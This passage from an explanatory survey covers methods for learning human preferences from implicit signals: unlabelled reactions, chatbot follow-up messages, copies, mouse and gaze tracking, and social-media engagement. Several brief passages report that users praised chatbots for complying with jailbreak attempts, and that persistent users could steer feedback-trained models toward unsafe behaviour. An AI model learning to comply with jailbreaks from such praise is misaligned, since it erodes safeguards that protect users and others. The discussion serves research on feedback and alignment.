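### Learning what a reaction means

In the methods described so far, the learner knows or assumes how a person's wants produce their behaviour. Interaction-grounded learning assumes much less. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's nerve signals and a smart speaker whose owner has her own way of sounding annoyed. The system sees a situation, acts, and receives a reaction that nobody has labelled as good or bad. It has to learn what the reaction means while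 also learning how to act.

This is possible under three assumptions. The reaction must carry some information about whether the action succeeded. It must depend only on success, so that the owner sounds equally annoyed by a wrong song and a wrong weather report. Random actions must fail most of the time.

The method trains a policy together with a decoder, which turns each reaction into a score between 0 and 1. It looks for the pair that gets the highest decoded score compared with acting at random. Let v be the policy's true success rate, v₀ the success rate of random actions, and d the decoder's average score for reactions to successes minus its average score for reactions to failures. Since reactions depend only on success, the advantage over random actions is

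(v − v₀) × d

The method can compute this product without knowing v. But the product is also positive when both factors are negative, which happens when the policy systematically chooses wrong actions and the decoder reads annoyance as delight. The third assumption addresses this problem. If one of ten possible actions is right, v₀ is 0.1. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder then scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the fully inverted pair scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1, so the method picks the correct pair. With only two actions, the method fails because both pairs score 0.5.

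Xie and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. The system guessed which digit a picture showed, then received a picture of a one if it was correct and a zero if it was wrong, without being told which meant correct. After training on 60,000 random guesses, it identified 82.2% of digits correctly. A system that received the true reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one given the right answers reached 90.6%. The first two results each varied by more than four points between runs, so the 3.4-point gap between them was small. The pictures stood in for human reactions but were far less noisy than real ones.

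Xie and colleagues show that a simpler approach, sorting the reactions into groups and guessing which group means success, can't work in general. Suppose success always produces one particular digit and failure produces any of the other nine. If the system guesses at random, all ten digits appear equally often, so it can't tell from the reactions alone which digit means success. It also has to look at what it did before each reaction.

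### Different people, different signals

The second assumption is hard to defend for real users. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) relaxed part of it by letting the reaction also depend on the action. For example, a brain signal may reflect what is on the screen as well as whether it is right. The method still assumed that everyone reacts the same way.

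Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, let each user have her own signals. Their recommender takes a reaction as a sign of strong feeling if it more than doubles the probability that the person saw a particular item, a threshold that follows from Bayes' rule. If people are indifferent to more than half of what they see, then for any item

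P(item | indifferent) = P(indifferent | item) × P(item) / P(indifferent) < P(item) / ½ = 2 × P(item)

If the site shows ten items equally often, an indifferent reaction can't raise any item's probability above 20%. If a reaction raises an item's probability to 25%, the user must have liked or disliked it.

In one simulation, 100 artificial users reacted with 100 words, and half of the users meant the opposite of the other half. The method sorted the users and the words into the correct two groups. Another simulation used 2016 posts from the Facebook pages of five American news organisations. Maghakian and colleagues compared their method with two rewards modelled on ones Facebook had used, one favouring emoji reactions and the other comments. Rewarding comments increased dissatisfaction among simulated readers of ABC News, Fox News and The New York Times, while the personalised method did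 about equally well for all five audiences. On a real image recommender, the personalised method produced slightly more clicks and far fewer dislikes than a system trained to maximise clicks.

The news result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers simulated reactions under their own assumption that each reader expresses satisfaction the same way for every post. Real readers may send a heart to a rescued dog and an angry face to a good investigation of a corrupt mayor. In the simulation, an angry face always meant dissatisfaction, so with real readers the method might learn to hide the investigation. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that reactions can depend on content, and say that the problem has no solution if that dependence is unrestricted.

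*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) later gave the first proof that, in the personalised setting, the average loss per decision compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to tasks with several steps and one reaction at the end, such as a chat in which the user comments only on the final answer. Extra steps slow the learning down. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average loss after a million attempts is about 0.01 for single decisions and 0.03 for sequences.

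In a sequence of exchanges, a conversation can also go so badly that every reply gets the same reaction. The system then can't tell whether all the replies are good or all are bad, so a designer has to supply the value. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an artificial three-step task in which 30% of users gave reversed signals. The average reward approached 0.7, and the best possible was 0.729. On two-turn dialogues for booking restaurants and films, it reached 0.95 out of 1, though a language model had written the wrong answers that the system had to avoid.

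### Learning from a collaborator's own work

In most robot-learning studies, the person's only job is to teach the robot. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied people who also had their own task. The robot fetched pizza ingredients, and the person assembled the pizza and could press a button to approve or disapprove of what the robot had just done.

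The robot treats each of her actions as a choice from everything she could have done at that moment. If she reaches for the mushrooms when the peppers are also within reach, the robot counts the mushrooms as accepted and the peppers as rejected. The reward has one part for finishing the pizza, which the robot knows, and one for her preferences, which it has to learn. A single list of weights describes her preferences about both her own actions and the robot's, so the robot can learn what to bring next from what she does. It treats her button presses as choices among its own actions and includes them in the same calculation.

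In simulations, combining her actions with the button presses improved the robot's estimate of her preferences, and Candon and colleagues report "a similar trend" with real users. The simulations are the stronger evidence, but the simulated cooks followed the same noisy-choice formula the robot used to interpret them. Real cooks may take the mushrooms first because the bowl is closer. They may also want a helper to work differently than they do, in which case the shared weights would mislead the robot.

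### Training people to fit the model

These methods all adjust the model to suit people, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to do the reverse. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1, and reaching the destination added 50.

Two theories of how people compare such clips can make opposite predictions. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. In one clip, the vehicle makes three moves straight towards it and loses 3 points. In the other, it wanders off, collects two coins, loses only 1 point, and ends up 13 moves away. The partial return theory assumes that people compare the total points within each clip, so it predicts that they will prefer the second. The regret theory assumes that people compare how far each clip falls short of the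 best possible play. The first vehicle can still finish with −3 + 50 − 7 = 40 points, and the second with −1 + 50 − 13 = 36, so this theory predicts that people will prefer the first. An algorithm that assumes the wrong theory will learn the wrong reward even if people answer honestly.

The researchers taught all participants the scoring rules, then tried to make their answers fit one theory or the other. Showing them each clip's partial return or regret worked for both theories and improved the learned rewards, but it requires knowing the true reward, which in practice is what the developer is trying to learn. Training participants to calculate one of the two quantities also made their answers fit the corresponding theory better. The training in partial return carried over to a different game, but the training in regret did not, possibly because the calculations had tired the participants.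 Rewording the question had significant effects only for some theories in some settings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. One objection is that, outside a game with published scores, nobody can check whether they have succeeded. Someone taught to add up points may stop reporting things she cares about that earn none. The model would then fit her answers better but describe what she wants less accurately. The study itself gives reason for concern, because the rewards the algorithm learned from people trained in partial return performed comparatively poorly, even though the training made their answers fit that theory more closely.

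One defence of the approach is that no way of asking is neutral. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that the phrasing of a question can influence the preferences people state, so a developer who leaves the wording to chance is influencing them too. Deliberately training people is easier to justify when it helps them report something they already want, such as reaching the destination quickly, than when it tells them what should count. To know which has happened, a developer needs evidence from outside the trained answers, for instance from asking people whether they are happy with what the resulting system does.

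## Turning chatbot conversations into training data

Chatbot users often say whether they are happy with an answer without being asked. They write "thanks", "that's wrong" or "I meant the other file", usually because they want the next answer to be better. If software can sort these messages reliably, any conversation that continues past the first answer could become training data.

### Reading the next message

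An early attempt, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), sorted follow-up messages into five types. A user can rephrase the request, point out a mistake and explain how to fix it, point out a mistake without explaining, ask for something the answer left out, or express approval. One of the researchers labelled 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all. Only nine instances were positive, which fits chatbot users' tendency to comment mainly when an answer fails.

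They then had a language model look for feedback in the same conversations. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed about two-fifths of the real feedback. Some of the errors are debatable. For example, one user asked how the chatbot worked, got an answer, and then asked whether he could make one on his own computer. The model classified this as a complaint that the answer was incomplete, but he may have just become curious. The model never mixed up praise and criticism. On the full collection, it produced about 174,000 examples.

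Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small language models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human rater preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons. This was an easy test, because the originals had been trained only to continue text, not to converse. Training on almost any set of reasonable chatbot answers might have produced much of the same gain.

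Praise and complaints concern one answer at a time, but developers usually train on pairs of answers, one better than the other. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built such pairs from complaints in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. GPT-4 checked every message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. It found at least one sign in about 13% of 148,715 conversations. The answer that provoked a complaint became the worse one in a pair. GPT-4 then summarised what the user seemed to want, such as shorter and more direct answers, and used that summary as an instruction to write the better one.

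This produced 20,281 pairs, but the users never saw the "better" answers. Each pair combines a user's real complaint with GPT-4's prediction of what would have satisfied that user.

Training on the pairs raised the score of Microsoft's Phi 3 model from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers. Most of the improvement probably came from GPT-4's writing, because Phi 3 reached 32.5% when Shi and colleagues trained it on pairs that GPT-4 had written and ranked without user feedback. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly lower when trained on the pairs based on feedback than on the pairs made without it (39.4% against 40.6%). The feedback helped more on requests like the ones it came from. On WildChat conversations held back from training, a LLaMA 3 model trained with user feedback beat one trained without it in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%.

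### Does the complaint help?

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to separate the value of a user's complaint from the value of having a better model write the answer. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, once from the original request alone and once with the first answer and the complaint as well. They then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 rewrites of each kind and tested them on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones.

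| Trained on rewrites of WildChat answers | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Seeing the complaints helped on short questions but hurt on detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a detailed request leaves little to guess, so a model trained to anticipate unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely.

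They also found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these requests, they found users praising chatbots for answering questions the chatbots should have refused. Many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to ignore its safety rules. Reinforcing every praised answer would therefore train the model to comply with jailbreak attempts.

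In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), the 2024 team disputed the conclusion that follow-ups are too noisy to be useful, arguing that the usual way of scoring the rewrites was at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete all users instead of only inactive ones. They asked a small and a large language model to improve each answer, with or without a simulated complaint explaining the fix, and did the same with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

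| | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, small model | 43% | 78% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |

A separate language model then compared the two rewrites without the complaint, as in many evaluations, and often failed to detect the improvement. Among real cases where only the rewrite based on the complaint had fixed the problem, it picked that rewrite 54% of the time for the small model and 34% for the large one. In a further test, a model was worse at judging fixes to errors that it could not correct without help. If a chatbot fails to detect that a command would delete every account, a similar model is unlikely to reward a corrected version. This fits an earlier result from Liu and colleagues, whose automatic scorer preferred the rewrite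 based on the complaint 19% of the time when given only the original request and 48% when also given the complaint.

The evidence from planted errors is strong, because the researchers knew what the error was and human checkers mostly agreed with the automatic verdicts. The evidence from real complaints is weaker, because an answer counted as fixed if a language model judged that it addressed the complaint, which favours an answer written with knowledge of the complaint. Agreement with human checkers was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models on the improved answers, so they have not explained why Mistral did so much worse on WildBench.

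Even a clear complaint may be the wrong thing to teach a model that many people use. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has explained what she wants, but others who ask for one may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model check which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should.

### Learning from hindsight

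A newer method skips the sorting and the rewriting. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a chatbot can often correct itself once it has read the user's next message. They show the model the original conversation again, this time with the follow-up included, and measure how likely it now finds each token (a word or part of a word) of its first answer. The training signal for each token is

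A = log [ P(token | conversation and follow-up) / P(token | conversation) ]

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she asked for only YES or NO. If the word "water" originally had a probability of 0.5 after "YES" and drops to 0.05 once the model has seen the objection, its signal is ln(0.05 / 0.5) = −2.3, and training makes the word less likely there. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its signal is +0.12, and training makes it slightly more likely. The model learns to drop the explanation and keep the answer. When the follow-up is unrelated to the answer, such as a request for 27 times 4 after the model drafts an email, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

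Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 of the WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected. Qwen3-8B improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five measures. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding questions. Training Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations instead produced smaller gains and a loss of 0.6 points on the same difficult questions. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the log, many of which were by older models, cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from imitation.

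The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Real users would be harder to please, because the same language model both played the user and judged the results.

Learning this quickly from one person carries risks. If a user asks for a more formal version of a work email, the method makes "Hey" less likely in future drafts, which suits that user but may not suit others who share the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that a persistent user could steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method doesn't distinguish honest corrections from malicious ones.

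### Learning from edits

Users also correct chatbots by editing a chatbot's drafts. Each edit provides a training pair, the original draft and a better version written by the person who wanted the text. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Ge Gao and colleagues that infers a user's underlying preferences from such edits, but Liu and colleagues note that most work on feedback from deployed systems covers only a narrow range of tasks.

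Edits still need interpretation. If a user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in an invitation, she is supplying a fact the chatbot couldn't have known, and training a model to prefer "Thursday" would teach it nothing useful. If she cuts three sentences of pleasantries, she is probably revealing a preference. The text she leaves alone is weaker evidence of what she likes, since she may have fixed the worst paragraph and run out of time.

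### When nobody copies the answer

Many users neither reply nor edit. They may copy the answer, or they may do nothing, and a developer has to decide what doing nothing means. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented a method called ImplicitRM at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden factors:

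Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the log shows a copy. Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, and T is 1 if she would act on an answer she likes. The log shows a copy only when Y* and T are both 1. People often copy a useful fact into a document but rarely copy a line from a friendly chat, however much they enjoyed it, so T varies from one conversation to another. T plays the same role as the chance of seeing a search result, except that a search engine can measure that chance by swapping results.

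Suppose the model currently estimates that a user likes a certain kind of answer with probability 0.6 and acts with probability 0.3. If the two are independent, there are four possible groups:

| Group | Share of all answers | Share of uncopied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, and the user acts | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | none, since these are the copies |
| Liked, but the user doesn't act | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.42 ÷ 0.82 = 0.51 |
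| Disliked by a user who would have acted | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.12 ÷ 0.82 = 0.15 |
| Disliked by a user who wouldn't have acted | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.28 ÷ 0.82 = 0.34 |

Users therefore liked slightly more than half of the answers they didn't copy. The simplest way to train on copies is to treat every uncopied answer as a failure, which would be wrong about half the time.

ImplicitRM uses these shares as weights in a loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The loss has two parts, one for p, the estimated probability of liking, and one for t, the estimated probability of acting. For an uncopied answer they are

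preference loss = −0.51 × log p − 0.49 × log(1 − p)

propensity loss = −0.15 × log t − 0.85 × log(1 − t)

The weight of 0.49 is the total for the two groups who disliked the answer, and 0.15 is the weight for the one group who would have acted. A copied answer counts fully as liked and acted on, so its losses are −log p and −log t. The training algorithm computes the weights from its current estimates, holds the weights fixed while it adjusts the estimates, and then repeats. The preference estimate becomes the reward model.

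### How unbiased is it?

Wang and colleagues prove that the preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would compute if she knew what every user liked. The proof assumes the group probabilities are correct. But getting them right requires knowing how often people like each kind of answer and how often they act, and the first of these is what the model is being trained to predict.

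The log can't supply the missing information, because the rate of copying depends only on the product of the two probabilities. Several very different explanations produce the same log:

| Chance of liking | Chance of acting | Answers copied | Uncopied answers that were liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 18% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 18% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 18% | 88% |

More training on the same kind of answer doesn't help either. If the model starts from the first row, it counts the 18% of answers that people copied as fully liked and the other 82% as 0.51 liked, which averages to 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.51 = 0.60, the estimate it started with. If it starts from the second row, it gets 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.15 = 0.30, which is again its starting estimate. Patterns across different kinds of answers may favour one explanation, but only through assumptions built into the network about how liking and acting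 vary. A developer could find out which explanation is right by asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer. If 60% did and 18% copied it, the chance of acting must be 0.3.

The experiments don't show how well the method handles this problem in real logs. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets with explicit ratings, labelled each answer as liked or disliked, and simulated the copies. The simulated chance of acting depended only on whether the answer was liked, with some random adjustment to the number of copies. Whether the conversation was a factual question or a friendly chat had no effect, even though that difference was the reason for estimating T.

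On these simulated logs, ImplicitRM predicted the hidden ratings better than 15 other methods by the measure called R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating uncopied answers as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

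ImplicitRM's lead over the best competitors is much smaller than over the simplest method, and some competitors had a lower average absolute error on the first two datasets. Its advantage was largest when copies were scarce. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher than the simplest method's when one in ten liked answers led to a copy, but only 0.10 higher when nine in ten did. Removing either the allowance for silent approval or the varying chance of acting made its predictions worse on all three datasets.

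Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train two chatbots to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, one chatbot gave safe responses 92.6% of the time with ImplicitRM, 90.6% with the best competing reward model they tried, and 83.8% with the simplest. But the simulated users in this test copied safe answers, because an answer counted as "liked" when the dataset rated it as less harmful. Real users who ask for dangerous instructions are more likely to copy the answers that provide them, just as the jailbreakers in the chat logs praised the chatbots that complied. If the reward model learned from those users' copying, the same method could make a chatbot less safe.

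ImplicitRM also treats every copied answer as a sign of approval, so a user who pastes an answer into an email to complain about it would count as satisfied. Wang and colleagues leave accidental clicks to future work.

### Watching people read

A user who doesn't copy anything still moves the mouse and looks at the screen. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* introduces IFLLM, a dataset of the behaviour of 59 paid workers over 1,336 questions. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions about each, either to one chatbot or to two side by side. About ten times a second, software recorded mouse position and estimated gaze through an ordinary webcam. After each answer, the workers rated it or said which they preferred. The researchers removed 24 other workers after checking their summaries of the conversations and how much they had read.

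In the recordings, some people read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the answer. The mouse followed the eyes closely on long answers, because people had to scroll, but only weakly on short ones.

Reward models that used only the text of the two answers correctly predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on the data, was right 53% of the time. A random forest, a method that combines many simple decision rules, reached 64% when it also used reading times and positions from the mouse and gaze recordings.

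The true gain is probably smaller than nine points. The researchers picked the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including those they later tested on, so the test answers had already influenced the selection. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. Some features also covered the time workers spent entering their judgements, which people don't do in ordinary use.

The researchers next used each predictor's guesses to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 10, and the table shows how much the average score rose above that of the same models before this step:

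| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of the predictor | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| The workers' own stated choices | not applicable | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |

The predictor without gaze produced the largest gain, although it was slightly less accurate than the one with gaze. The researchers suspect that the version with gaze had fitted noise in the webcam data. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the gain from mouse and gaze together is hard to distinguish from the gain from text alone, while the gain from the mouse alone is clearly larger. The predictors also supplied a confidence for each guess, which let training concentrate on the clearest cases. The stated choices came without one, so their low figure doesn't mean that mouse data is a better guide to what people prefer. In a small check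 on 30 prompts, human raters also favoured the model trained with mouse and gaze data over its earlier version, but two raters' overall scores for the same answers agreed only weakly.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, this kind can't score an answer that nobody has read, so a company would have to record more users in every round of training.

That makes privacy a continuing problem. The workers in the study consented, and the researchers kept no video and replaced the workers' identifiers before releasing the data. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* warns that its results might encourage companies to track mouse or even eye movements without consent. A website can record mouse movements without asking for camera access, so users may not notice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis and lingers over the paragraph on survival rates would reveal a worry she never typed.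 The evidence so far gives developers little reason to use the webcam as well, since the chatbots improved more without it.

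## When behaviour misreports what people want

Mouse tracking and the corrections for position and video length help a developer measure more accurately what people do. Even perfect measurements can lead to the wrong target, because people sometimes do things they would rather not do. Someone who opens an infuriating post and stays to read the comments may wish she had never seen it.

### The host and the bowl of chips

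*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that she wants more and refills it. She empties it again and goes home wishing she had eaten less. The host is generous and observant, but he wrongly assumes that people want whatever they consume. He would probably have been right about a bowl of salad.

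Social media platforms often rely on the same assumption, and Kleinberg and colleagues modelled the consequences mathematically. To rule out greed as the explanation, they imagine a platform whose owners want only to make users happy. The owners can see how long each user stays, but not how much the user benefits from the visit.

Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self goes on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting enough. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app, and can close it only when the impulsive self isn't tempted. Four numbers describe the user's situation:

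- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while she is still interested.
- W is what she would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q, the span, is the probability after each item that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self to continue.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the deliberate self is interested and gains v − W from each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, she has had enough, but the impulsive self carries on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

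items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net gain per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net gain would be negative, the deliberate self doesn't open the app. The table sets W to 1 and compares an original feed with three modified versions.

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per visit | Net gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
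| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Better | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 21 |

All three changes double the length of a visit, so they would score the same in an A/B test that measured only time spent. But the better feed doubles the user's gain, while the other two halve it. The padded feed's effect does not involve the impulsive self. It is like a long series of instructional videos on something that one short video could have explained.

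If the owners keep making the original feed more moreish, visits grow to 15 items, at which point the user's gain reaches zero. If they make it any more moreish, she stops coming. In the data, engagement rises steadily and then collapses, which fits the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes her account.

Tempting items may also be more valuable, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p. As moreishness increases, the user's gain first rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5, when visits last roughly six items. It then falls, reaching zero by the time visits last almost 20 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's gain only up to about six items per visit, beyond which it keeps rising while the gain falls.

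Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's gain if no item is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable. They give the example of calculus tutorials, which few people watch compulsively, so the most viewed one may well be the best.

The model treats the deliberate self's preferences as the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that normative assumptions of this kind are unavoidable, but some people would reject this one. Someone who planned to read a report and watched comedy instead may be glad she did. The model also leaves out habit, since the items a user has already seen don't change how tempting the next one is. It shows that time spent can mislead even well-meaning owners, but finding out how often it does requires evidence from real feeds.

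### What Twitter's algorithm selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected with the tweets that users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person. As a baseline, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The baseline separates the algorithm's choices from users' choices of whom to follow.

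The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD moves a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

| What participants reported | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
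| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of her own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The last two rows compare the algorithm's selection with what people said they wanted. Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement fails in general. But the algorithm failed on political tweets, where participants preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's internal experiments had already found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

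Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents, which made the feed more one-sided. It showed less hostility towards her own side but about as much towards the other.

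The researchers largely avoided this side effect by choosing tweets without hostility when several had the same score, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. A real platform could also choose from many more than twenty tweets, and readers might welcome civil posts from opponents if any were available. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and rating so many tweets may have tired them.

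### Hiding toxic posts

The audit measured what people said about individual tweets. Measuring how they behave when a feed changes requires an experiment. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a random group, it also hid toxic posts and comments for six weeks. The extension used software that estimates what share of readers would call a text rude or disrespectful, and it hid anything above 30%. This removed 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

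People who saw less toxic material used the sites less. An engagement index combining time, posts, reactions and advertising fell by 0.054 SD. They spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, or 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other websites, especially other social media such as Reddit. Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

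If engagement measured welfare, these people would have been worse off without the insults. To test that interpretation, the researchers showed posts to another 4,120 people and varied how toxic they were. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although this earned them nothing and took up their time. The researchers then asked how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a similar neutral one. Profanity made no clear difference to the amount they asked for, and people found the profane post more entertaining than the polite version. Curiosity therefore led people to click on some things they disliked and some things they enjoyed.

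A later experiment makes it harder to conclude that people would be better off without toxic posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit and followed 664 people. Filtering toxic content for six weeks worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts doesn't alone explain the result.

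The filtered group also became lonelier. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities or organisations, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics. People may click on a rude post from a cousin partly because they want to know what is happening among the people around them. A platform that treated every click on a toxic post as a lapse would hide that news from them.

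Asking users might not have revealed the harm either, because people in the filtered group were no more likely than others to report that their social media experience had changed. The researchers suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them. They don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating, since hateful content can harm people who never see the feed.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

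Researchers who use browser extensions can hide or reorder the posts a platform has selected, but they can't control how it selects them. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues avoided this problem by using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, 2026), they randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third reduced the influence of extremely active users, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive ones.

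Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports on an experiment with three Bluesky feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. The three groups posted, liked and shared at similar rates. Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment lasted only two months, but it is good evidence that a platform can show people less outrage without making them enjoy it less.

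*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger trial, supports the same conclusion. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users across three platforms for six months, and reports that the alternatives reduced hostility between political camps without sacrificing engagement. Hiding toxic posts made people use social media less, but other ways of improving a feed do not necessarily have that effect.

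### The case for trusting behaviour

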